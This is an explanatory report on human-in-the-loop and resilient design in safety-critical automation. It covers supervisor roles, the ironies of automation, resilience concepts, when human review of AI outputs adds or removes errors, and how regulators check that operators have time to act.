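# Human-in-the-loop and resilient design in safety-critical automation

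## What human-in-the-loop and resilience mean

Human-in-the-loop design and resilient design are two principles for dividing work between people and automation where a failure can kill people or cut off a service they depend on, such as in aircraft, hospitals, power grids and chemical plants. Human-in-the-loop design keeps a person able to decide or intervene. Resilient design keeps the whole system working, or lets it recover, when something nobody planned for happens.

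Adaptive cruise control illustrates the problem that both human-in-the-loop and resilient design address. The system holds a set speed and brakes by itself when the car ahead slows. The driver steers and watches the road but doesn't have to control the speed for most of the trip. If the system misses a stopped vehicle, the driver has a few seconds to notice that the car is not slowing, work out why, and brake. In this report, the driver is a supervisor, which means anyone who has to approve, monitor, correct or take over from automation, whatever their job title.

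### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

In control engineering, a loop is a repeated cycle of measuring a process and acting on it. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, as DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop*. Debates about weapons added a middle position. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, which DiNapoli quotes, distinguish robots that fire only on a human command, robots that fire by themselves but that an operator can override, and robots that fire without any human input.

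Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing, a test that also works outside weapons. A person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without them, as when a machine waits for approval before acting. A person is on the loop if the decision takes effect unless they stop or change it, as when a machine allows ten seconds for an objection and then acts. The two screens can look almost identical, but if the supervisor has left the room, only the second machine will act.

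Human Rights Watch used "out of the loop" to describe machines that work without people. In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, it describes a person who no longer follows what the automation is doing and so is slow or unable to take over. This report uses the second sense from here on, because a supervisor can be formally on the loop and still be out of it. In January 2018, a Tesla running its driver-assistance system hit a stationary fire truck on a California highway. According to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention and over-reliance on the system, as well as a design that let the driver disengage from driving.

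Such a driver has lost situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes the loss to poor displays, lapses of vigilance and the lower mental engagement of someone who watches instead of acting.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to stop using loop terminology. One of DiNapoli's complaints is that people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and the decision to switch the cruise control on, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed. Baum and Laux agree that the label depends on where the loop is drawn, and they apply it to a specific decision rather than a whole machine. Their example is a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes (in the loop),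 reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Naming the decision resolves that complaint but not DiNapoli's other one, that the label sets no minimum quality for the human contribution. Someone who clicks "approve" on every request is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, though they agree that this person provides no meaningful oversight. The label identifies who can stop what, but separate evidence is needed to show whether that person will stop it in time.

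### The supervisor's job

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns lawmakers against adding a person to an automated process based on loose assumptions about what people do well. A summary of the paper lists nine purposes that person might serve, and some of them, such as protecting the dignity of people affected by the decision, have little to do with preventing accidents. For safety, sorting supervisors by when they act is more useful than sorting them by purpose.

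| Job | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Before each action | The action does not happen | A driver confirms a lane change |
| Monitor | While the automation acts | The action goes ahead | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard |
| Backup | When the automation fails or reaches its limits | The system enters its fallback state, if it has one | A plant operator takes manual control |
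| Corrector after the fact | Once the action has taken effect | The error stands and may recur | A developer finds that a scan-reading tool has become less accurate, and retrains it |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) rank three things that human oversight can achieve, from least to most demanding. In a handover, the person takes control when the machine fails, which requires enough situation awareness to do so safely. In error detection, the person spots a wrong output and decides whether to override it, so the error has to be detectable. In what they call synergy, the person overrides the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A designer can do very little with a requirement for "human oversight" that doesn't specify which of the three is needed.

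One person often holds several of these jobs at once. Baum and Laux treat that as a design problem, because someone who must act for the process to run may be too involved to judge it impartially. They suggest placing an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's AI-written report while someone else monitors the tool's accuracy across thousands of patients.

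### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Much of the later work on supervision starts from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about chemical and other process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much of the work as possible, but the designer's own errors then become a source of trouble. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". With the easy, regular work gone, the operator mostly watches the automation and takes over when it goes wrong.

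Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent long enough only watching the process may control it like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

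It also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is an understanding of how the plant behaves, which people develop through practice and feedback and retrieve less easily the less they use it. The second is knowledge of what the plant is doing now, which takes time to build up. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once after hours of automatic running acts on very little information.

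Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automated plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment was inadequate for the decision, the operator has no good basis for judging the results either.

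Bainbridge's last irony is that the best automation may require the most operator training, because it rarely needs a person and so gives its operators the least practice. She argued that plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations would not be able to match.

Bainbridge bases this argument on other people's studies and does not estimate how often the ironies cause accidents or how many accidents automation prevents. She also reports evidence that automation can improve performance. In one pair of comparisons, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in the crowded environment of a cockpit simulator. She therefore criticizes the assumption that people will be able to do whatever work automation leaves them, not automation in general.

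### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

Forty years later, Endsley argued that these problems had persisted. Endsley had already described them as an "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Endsley's evidence includes a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. This shows that the failure happens to trained professionals, but the study doesn't count the flights on which automation helped.

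Endsley adds five AI-specific ironies to Bainbridge's list. One of them, that AI was "still not that intelligent", described the systems of early 2023 and is now badly outdated. The other four have held up better because each describes a difficulty that grows as the AI improves.

- The more a system learns and adapts, the harder it is to understand. A machine-learning system has no explicit rules for anyone to read, and it may change after its users have learned how it behaves.
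- The more capable the system, the worse people become at making up for its gaps. They would need to know when their own awareness is low, and they are poor judges of that: a meta-analysis of 37 studies found little correlation between measured and self-reported situation awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the Autopilot system improved their awareness, and 45% reported more complacency.
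- Biases from the training data stay hidden, often even from developers. A person who sees the AI's recommendation before forming a view tends to start from it and look for confirmation.
- The more naturally the system communicates, the fewer clues it leaves about reliability. Fluent prose hides the sources, gaps and conflicts that would help a reader decide how far to trust it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. An agent may ask its user for permission so often that the user stops reading the requests and simply approves them, a pattern known as approval fatigue. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own accounts, but the mechanism is similar to what Bainbridge described.

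### Four meanings of resilience

"Resilience" is an even looser word than "loop". David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, sorted its technical uses into four groups in a paper he presented as a response to the word's sudden popularity (Woods, 2015). Eisenberg illustrates each group with a power grid in *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*.

Rebound means returning to normal after damage, as when crews quickly repair failed equipment. Robustness means withstanding the disturbances that designers anticipated, as when composite poles keep power lines standing through a storm. Graceful extensibility means extending a system's capacity when a surprise pushes it past what it was built to handle. Eisenberg's example is a backup generator. Sustained adaptability means staying able to adjust as conditions and needs change over the years, which Eisenberg illustrates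 with microgrids, small local networks that can support new functions.

The emergency room in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) is a better example of resilience than the generator, which was bought with blackouts in mind. After an event with mass casualties, an emergency room changes its priorities, its resources and the way its staff work together, rather than only running its normal routine faster. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance once events pass the system's limits. Woods argues that those limits are uncertain and keep moving, and that the people in charge usually overestimate how far the system is from them.

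From here on, resilience mostly means graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability, because coping with a surprise has so far depended heavily on people, while rebound and robustness can largely be engineered into equipment ahead of time. Repair and strong components still matter, though the two can conflict. Eisenberg notes that composite poles resist storms better than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace.

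### Where the two principles support each other, and where they collide

People supply much of the adaptability that automation lacks. Crootof and colleagues point out that a human driver would steer around a kangaroo at night even if they had never seen one, whereas algorithms can fail when a situation differs even slightly from those they were built for. AI has become more flexible since they wrote that in 2023, but nobody can test a system against unforeseen events. Woods observes that staff in many roles routinely spot bottlenecks and fill gaps before anyone else notices them. Managers under pressure to produce more can mistake the slack that makes this possible for idle capacity and cut it.

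Human oversight in turn depends on resilience. A supervisor with the authority to intervene can rescue a system only if it keeps running, or at least stays safe, long enough for them to act.

Human-in-the-loop design conflicts with resilience when every action needs a person's approval. The approval step makes the system safer on ordinary days, but it also means the system can work no faster than the approver. Suppose an approver needs 30 seconds for each decision and so can handle 120 an hour. Normally 60 requests arrive each hour, but a storm raises that to 300. After one hour of the storm, 180 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait another 90 minutes. Woods calls this condition saturation, meaning that current demands have used up the capacity to respond and left none for the next event.

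Moving the person from in the loop to on the loop removes the queue for human approval, which is why armed forces find it attractive. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, urging that change in 2020 so that decisions could come "at the speed of relevance". But errors then go through unless somebody catches them. Which arrangement is safer depends largely on whether the system can safely stop and wait for a person, as a chemical process with a cheap, simple shutdown can and an aircraft in flight cannot.

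Equipment design involves a similar conflict. Resilient equipment often degrades gracefully, losing functions step by step instead of all at once. Bainbridge warns that this can be dangerous when a person is monitoring the equipment, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault also hides it until it is beyond control. She therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. Equipment can degrade gracefully and still fail obviously if it signals each loss of function, but this has to be deliberately designed in.

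### Opaque and fast automation

Two properties of automation can cause even a competent, alert supervisor to fail. Both depend on the person and the decision as well as the machine, so the same machine can have them for one supervisor and not for another.

Automation is opaque when its supervisor cannot tell, from the information available and in time to act, whether a particular output is right. Not knowing how the software works is neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity. A radiologist who has no idea how an algorithm detects bleeding in the brain may still be able to judge its output by looking at the region it highlights. Conversely, a pilot may be unable to work out what an autopilot is about to do even though all its rules are documented. Endsley's account of what a supervisor needs to see includes what the system has perceived, what it is trying to do, what it will do next and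 how well it can handle the present situation.

Automation is fast, in the sense that matters here, when a supervisor needs longer to respond than the time budget allows. The time budget runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which action still helps. The response includes noticing the sign, understanding it, choosing what to do and doing it:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act > time budget

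If those four take 4, 6, 2 and 3 seconds, the supervisor needs 15 seconds. The automation is then too fast to supervise in real time if only 10 seconds are available, but not if a minute is, even though the computer runs at the same speed in both cases. The number of steps can also make automation too fast to supervise. An AI agent may give its user ample time to check any single step but still, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, produce steps faster than the user can meaningfully review them.

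Opacity and speed compound each other. Opaque automation takes longer to understand, which can leave the supervisor too little time to intervene when there would otherwise have been enough. An explanation helps only if the supervisor has time to read it, and Endsley cautions that in many real-time jobs there is none. Bainbridge proposed that the computer make decisions using methods and at a rate that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She saw no useful role for manual response to failures that unfold within a few seconds and give no warning. A process that can fail this way needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and should not be built if no such response can be provided and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

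## Deciding which tasks a person should keep

A designer first has to decide which parts of a job the automation will do and how much of each part it will do by itself, which is called the level of automation. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank set out a ten-level scale. Low on the scale, the machine offers a person some options. Further up, it carries out its own choice unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts alone.

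A single level of automation is too coarse to describe most real systems, because a machine can do one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The designer sets a level of automation for each function.

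### The four functions in a heart clinic and a power grid

The medical example is software that helps cardiologists report on aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The software, described in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), uses the measurements from a heart ultrasound, not the images, to estimate how likely the narrowing is to be severe.

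*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, provides the industrial example of power grid congestion. A grid is congested when the current through a line, or another quantity such as voltage, exceeds a safe limit. Engineers now look for a remedy largely by hand and check it in a simulator. Grid operators have proposed an AI assistant that would recommend remedies in real time.

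| Function | Heart-valve reporting | Grid congestion with the proposed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff record the ultrasound and take measurements | Instruments and forecasts supply the state of the grid |
| Analysing it | Software estimates the probability of severe disease, and the cardiologist also judges the scan | The assistant works out which remedies would relieve the overload |
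| Choosing | The cardiologist settles the diagnosis and whether to refer the patient | The assistant recommends, and the operator decides |
| Acting | Doctors investigate further or treat the valve | The operator has lines switched or generation changed |

The level of automation can differ even within one function. On a power grid, a person chooses most remedies, but a line that overheats for too long disconnects automatically.

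Mussi and colleagues also describe two ways of rescheduling delayed trains. In one, the AI detects the problem, chooses a new schedule and puts it into effect, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, dispatchers and an AI assistant both propose schedules and check each other's. The trains, tracks and delays are the same in both, but the first leaves the dispatcher to correct the AI's decisions afterwards, while the second keeps the dispatcher involved in choosing the schedule.

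The scheme lays out the options but includes no recommendation. It does allow a more precise description of the heart clinic than "AI-assisted". The software and the cardiologist both do the analysis, and the cardiologist's answer prevails. The cardiologist is therefore reviewing the software's work rather than dividing the labour with it, and the two arrangements have had different results.

### Why lists of human strengths mislead

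Designers traditionally assigned tasks by comparing people with machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what each does better, for use in air traffic control, and designers gave each task to whichever was listed as better at it.

A designer who uses such a list assumes that the rest of the job stays the same when a machine takes over part of it. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard, and misreads 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. That makes 28 errors, or 2.8%. If software takes over the easy scans, the radiologist's error rate rises to 10% with no loss of skill, more than three times the 2.8% that the designer might have planned for. The radiologist may also have new work to do, such as checking that the software has sorted the scans correctly.

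Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that dividing tasks by "who does what" cannot capture this change, because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine. In the extreme case, which Bainbridge described, operators are left with whatever tasks the designer could not automate.

The lists also go out of date. Diagnosis once seemed to belong in the human column. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases.

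### More automation helps until it fails

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to test what happens to people as automation takes on more of a task. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four functions or extended to a later one.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

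| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine results and a lighter workload, but also with worse performance when people suddenly had to do the task themselves. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the farther it falls.

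The damage appeared greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the result supports caution at that boundary but doesn't establish a general rule. Also, most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in complex workplaces from experiments like these, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

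Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level of automation that brings the benefits without making breakdowns worse, so a designer has to weigh one against the other. Suppose that more automation prevents one unit of harm in every hour of normal running but makes each breakdown 5,000 units worse. It reduces total harm only if breakdowns are, on average, more than 5,000 hours apart. If operators must be able to take over, Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping them involved in choosing and acting. On the grid, that favours an assistant that forecasts overloads and compares remedies over one that applies the remedy by itself.

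### When a reviewer adds errors

Much of the AI now entering hospitals and offices handles separate cases, and a person reviews each output before it takes effect. Nobody has to take over a running process, so the main question is whether the review removes more errors than it adds.

Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases, and its reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors, and the reviewer corrects 20 of them and leaves 30. The reviewer also replaces, on average, 28.5 of the 950 correct outputs with wrong ones. The total is 58.5 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

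error after review = AI error × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − AI error) × false override rate

Review reduces errors only if:

false override rate < AI error × catch rate ÷ (1 − AI error)

In this example the limit is 0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1%. The limit falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to override wrongly. If the AI erred in 1% of cases and the catch rate stayed at 40%, the limit would be only 0.4% of correct outputs.

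A reviewer also has to be selective, following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models a clinician who follows the AI equally often in both cases. The team's error rate is then a weighted average of the AI's and the clinician's, so the team can never do better than the more accurate of the two. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the clinician errs in 10%, and the clinician follows the AI 80% of the time, the team errs in 6%.

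Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a matching condition. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on becomes the final decision. The team then beats both of them if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. The reviewer in the example overrules the AI 48.5 times per 1,000 cases and is right in only 20 of them, so the condition is not met.

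Campagner and colleagues also published counts from seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Three of the seven give these rates:

| Task | AI error | Catch rate | False overrides | Limit for false overrides | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 19.8% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
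| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | 19.2% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 19.7% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 19.8% |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors, by far the highest rate of the three, but still made the results worse. The endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions caught far fewer errors but rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A designer who measures only how many errors reviewers catch would wrongly rank the radiologists above the endoscopists. The AI in the first two tasks was simulated, so the figures are better evidence about the reviewers than about any product.

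### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

So far every error has counted the same, but errors in safety work are rarely equally serious. For example, a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are dangerous, and the AI's 50 errors consist of 20 missed dangers and 30 false alarms. The reviewer corrects and introduces both kinds of error at the same rates as before. Review then prevents eight missed dangers but creates 2.4 new ones. It also removes 12 false alarms but adds 26.1. In the table, a missed danger counts 20 times as much as a false alarm.

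| Per 1,000 cases | AI alone | Reviewer can change any output | Reviewer can add warnings but not cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 20 | 14.4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 30 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| All errors | 50 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Cost, in false alarms | 430 | 332 | 296 |

Review still produces more errors, but now reduces the total harm from them by almost a quarter. With these figures, review is worthwhile whenever a missed danger is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Preventing the reviewer from cancelling warnings reduces the harm further, even though it gives the highest error rate of all. This restriction is a poor choice where false alarms are themselves dangerous, such as when a warning leads to surgery or shuts down a hospital's power.

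The result depends on which kind of error the reviewer makes. The AI correctly warns of 80 dangers here. If the reviewer dismissed 10% of those warnings instead of 3%, eight dangers would be missed, offsetting the eight that the reviewer caught. Above 10%, review increases the number of missed dangers, and the more harm each one does, the stronger the case against review. A designer therefore needs separate catch and false override rates for each kind of error.

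### What human-AI teams have achieved

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the human-AI teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

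The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and the team scored 69%, below the AI. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

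Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents in *AutoAnalysis* to find and analyse 420 papers on generative systems. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, so better AI has not by itself made people better at working with it. The second figure rests on the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

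Clinical studies have found similar results. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, appears more favourable because most of the studies reported benefits from teamwork. But they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

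The aortic stenosis study shows how a team can fall short. Five cardiologists at one American hospital each read 200 ultrasounds twice, once with the software's answer and once without, in random order and four weeks apart. The software flagged all 100 patients with severe disease, 18 of the 50 with moderate disease, and none of the 50 with mild or no disease.

Without the software, the cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases. With it they identified 83.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The software alone missed no severe cases, so the assisted cardiologists overrode a correct warning about 16 times in 100. If each reading is treated as a yes or no, the published accuracy scores imply that they also raised about seven false alarms among the 100 patients without severe disease. On that basis, an assisted cardiologist made about 23 errors, while the software alone made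 18, all of them false alarms. With the software, the cardiologists' reading time did fall by 24%, and their referral decisions improved.

There are good reasons not to replace the cardiologists on this evidence. The software's maker sponsored the study, and one author worked for the company. The software applies guideline thresholds that the researchers also used to define severe disease, which made a perfect score easier to get. In an earlier test on American patients, the software detected only 82.2% of severe cases.

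### Removing the reviewer, or keeping one for unfamiliar cases

According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 for removing physicians from a task once AI is reliably better at it, because a physician who checks the AI's work is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI, but evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues, who do not share those interests, supports their main argument. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it.

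*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that what matters in practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. This is the right comparison if a physician will be involved anyway, for instance because the law requires it. But it cannot show whether a physician should be involved, because both groups include one.

The better argument for keeping a person is that the tests did not cover every case. Emanuel and co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations, and that AI still behaves unpredictably when testers try to trip it up. A reviewer who makes results slightly worse on ordinary cases could still be worth having for their help with unusual ones.

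Review can reduce total errors if enough cases are unfamiliar. In the first example above, review added 8.5 errors per 1,000 ordinary cases. Suppose that on unfamiliar cases the AI is wrong half the time, and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors and falsely overrides 10% of its correct outputs. Review then cuts the error rate on those cases from 50% to 25%, or 250 fewer errors per 1,000. It breaks even if about 3.3% of all cases, or one in 30, are unfamiliar. If they are rarer, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more selective or the errors on unfamiliar cases are more serious.

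The 60% is the weak point of this argument, because nobody can measure a catch rate on cases that nobody has foreseen. A person who has approved thousands of correct outputs may also fail to notice a wrong one. The opposing argument relies on test scores, which cover only the kinds of cases in the test. For example, the software that found every severe case in one study found 82.2% in another.

The findings of Onnasch and colleagues also count against removing people from continuous processes. A hospital can postpone most scans if its software fails, but someone has to keep a power grid running.

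Designers can assign some cases or subtasks to the AI and others to people, instead of having a person review everything or nothing. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI teams that divided the labour in some way did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. This is only a correlation, and in 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues had found just three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to settle the question. But dividing the work avoids the problem in the break-even calculation, because the person can no longer spoil thousands of correct answers.

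The aortic stenosis study suggests how a hospital could divide cases between software and cardiologists. Playford and colleagues excluded patients with earlier aortic or mitral valve procedures, scans with poor images and records without the measurements the software needs. Their results don't support letting the software report on such patients alone, so those cases should go straight to a cardiologist. If the software proved better than the hospital's own cardiologists on the remaining patients, it could report on them by itself, with cardiologists checking a sample. They should check a sample because some unfamiliar cases will not fit any of the hospital's written exclusions.

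## Checking whether a person has time to act

An operator at a reactor that is losing coolant can't postpone a decision the way a cardiologist can set aside a difficult scan, so a designer who relies on that operator has to show that there will be time to respond. This means quantifying both the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, and the time available, called the time budget. The budget may be half an hour in a control room or a few seconds for a driver taking over from an automated car.

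### Estimating the time needed and the time available

Engineers calculate the time budget from a model of the process. The budget excludes the time before the alarm and the time that equipment needs to take effect. Suppose a tank will burst 20 minutes after its cooling fails. If the alarm sounds after 3 minutes and the emergency cooling needs 5 minutes to take effect, the operator has 12 minutes to act. The model should use the fastest plausible version of the fault.

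Analysts estimate the response time by breaking the job into steps, using simulators, and watching people do the work. Their estimates have to include the time it takes to stop other work, make sense of the alarms, phone colleagues and walk to the right valve.

Response times vary, and the average hides the slow ones. Suppose half the crews in a simulator respond within 60 seconds, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses. With a spread (σ) of 0.5, the average response takes 68 seconds. The share of responses that come too late is:

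share too late = 1 − Φ(ln(time budget ÷ median response time) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Time budget | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% |
| 90 seconds | 21% |
| 120 seconds | 8% |
| 180 seconds | 1.4% |
| 240 seconds | 0.3% |

With a budget of 90 seconds, well above the average response time, one response in five is late. Keeping late responses to one in 100 requires about 190 seconds, more than three times the median. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* covers a related method for nuclear plants. That method also starts from a median response time, and it allows separately for the delay before the first cue and the time to carry out the action.

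Timing the whole response is safer than timing each step and adding up the averages, because a crew that misreads the first alarm is likely to be slow at every step that follows.

Even a full set of trials overestimates people's ability to act in time. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guide to judging responses to fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts shows that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it within the available time, with a high success rate and under varying conditions.

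The guide also explains why real responses are slower than demonstrations. A door may be locked or a handwheel stiff. Smoke may force people to wear breathing apparatus, which some tolerate badly, and the person needed may be on the far side of the plant. Some steps cannot be rehearsed while the reactor is running. The designer therefore needs to take the slow end of the range of response times and add enough margin for someone to make a mistake, notice it and correct it.

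### The nuclear 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators use time guidelines as well as estimates to check whether a person has time to act. In its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a plant to be able to survive the accidents it was designed for without any help from its operators for about 30 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Some national rules have used 20 minutes.

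The 30-minute rule is based on the reasoning that people make most mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are stressed, face a mass of alarms and don't yet know what is happening. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Under the rule, designers must build automatic systems with enough capacity to cover those 30 minutes. US drafters were working on criteria for the same problem by 1973, and NRC says they recognised that they lacked adequate data.

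A design that passes the ordinary comparison can still fail under the rule. Suppose a crew is expected to be ready to act 18 minutes after the alarm and needs 10 minutes to do the job, with a time budget of 35 minutes. That leaves 7 minutes to spare. Under the rule, the safety case cannot assume that the crew starts before minute 30, so the earliest finish it can assume is minute 40, which is too late. The designer has to automate the action or lengthen the budget, for instance with a larger supply of cooling water.

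Even where early action is given no credit, operators may start a safety system before it starts itself, or restore one that has failed. However, ONR expects the design to stop them from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and, within minutes of the start of the accident, cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

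ONR allows shorter times where the job is simple. A crane driver, for example, is already in control of the load, has few possible faults to tell apart, and can deal with all of them by stopping the crane. The rule also applies only to conservative analysis of design-basis accidents. When analysts estimate a plant's overall risk, they use realistic response times. Thirty minutes is a crude figure, and larger tanks and extra automation cost money, but the rule protects against designers making optimistic estimates of response time because their design needs a fast operator.

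### Counting an alarm response as a layer of protection

In layer of protection analysis, engineers at chemical and oil plants list the safeguards between a fault and an accident, estimate how often each would fail when needed, and multiply those estimates. By convention, they assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. This is a planning figure, not a measured rate, and it applies only if the alarm works independently of whatever caused the fault, the operator has a clear, practised action to take, and there is enough time to take it, commonly ten minutes or more.

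Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm alerts the operator, and if the operator fails to correct the problem, an automatic trip shuts the process down. The trip fails one time in 100.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

If the pressure rises too quickly for the operator to respond, the plant has only the trip:

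0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years

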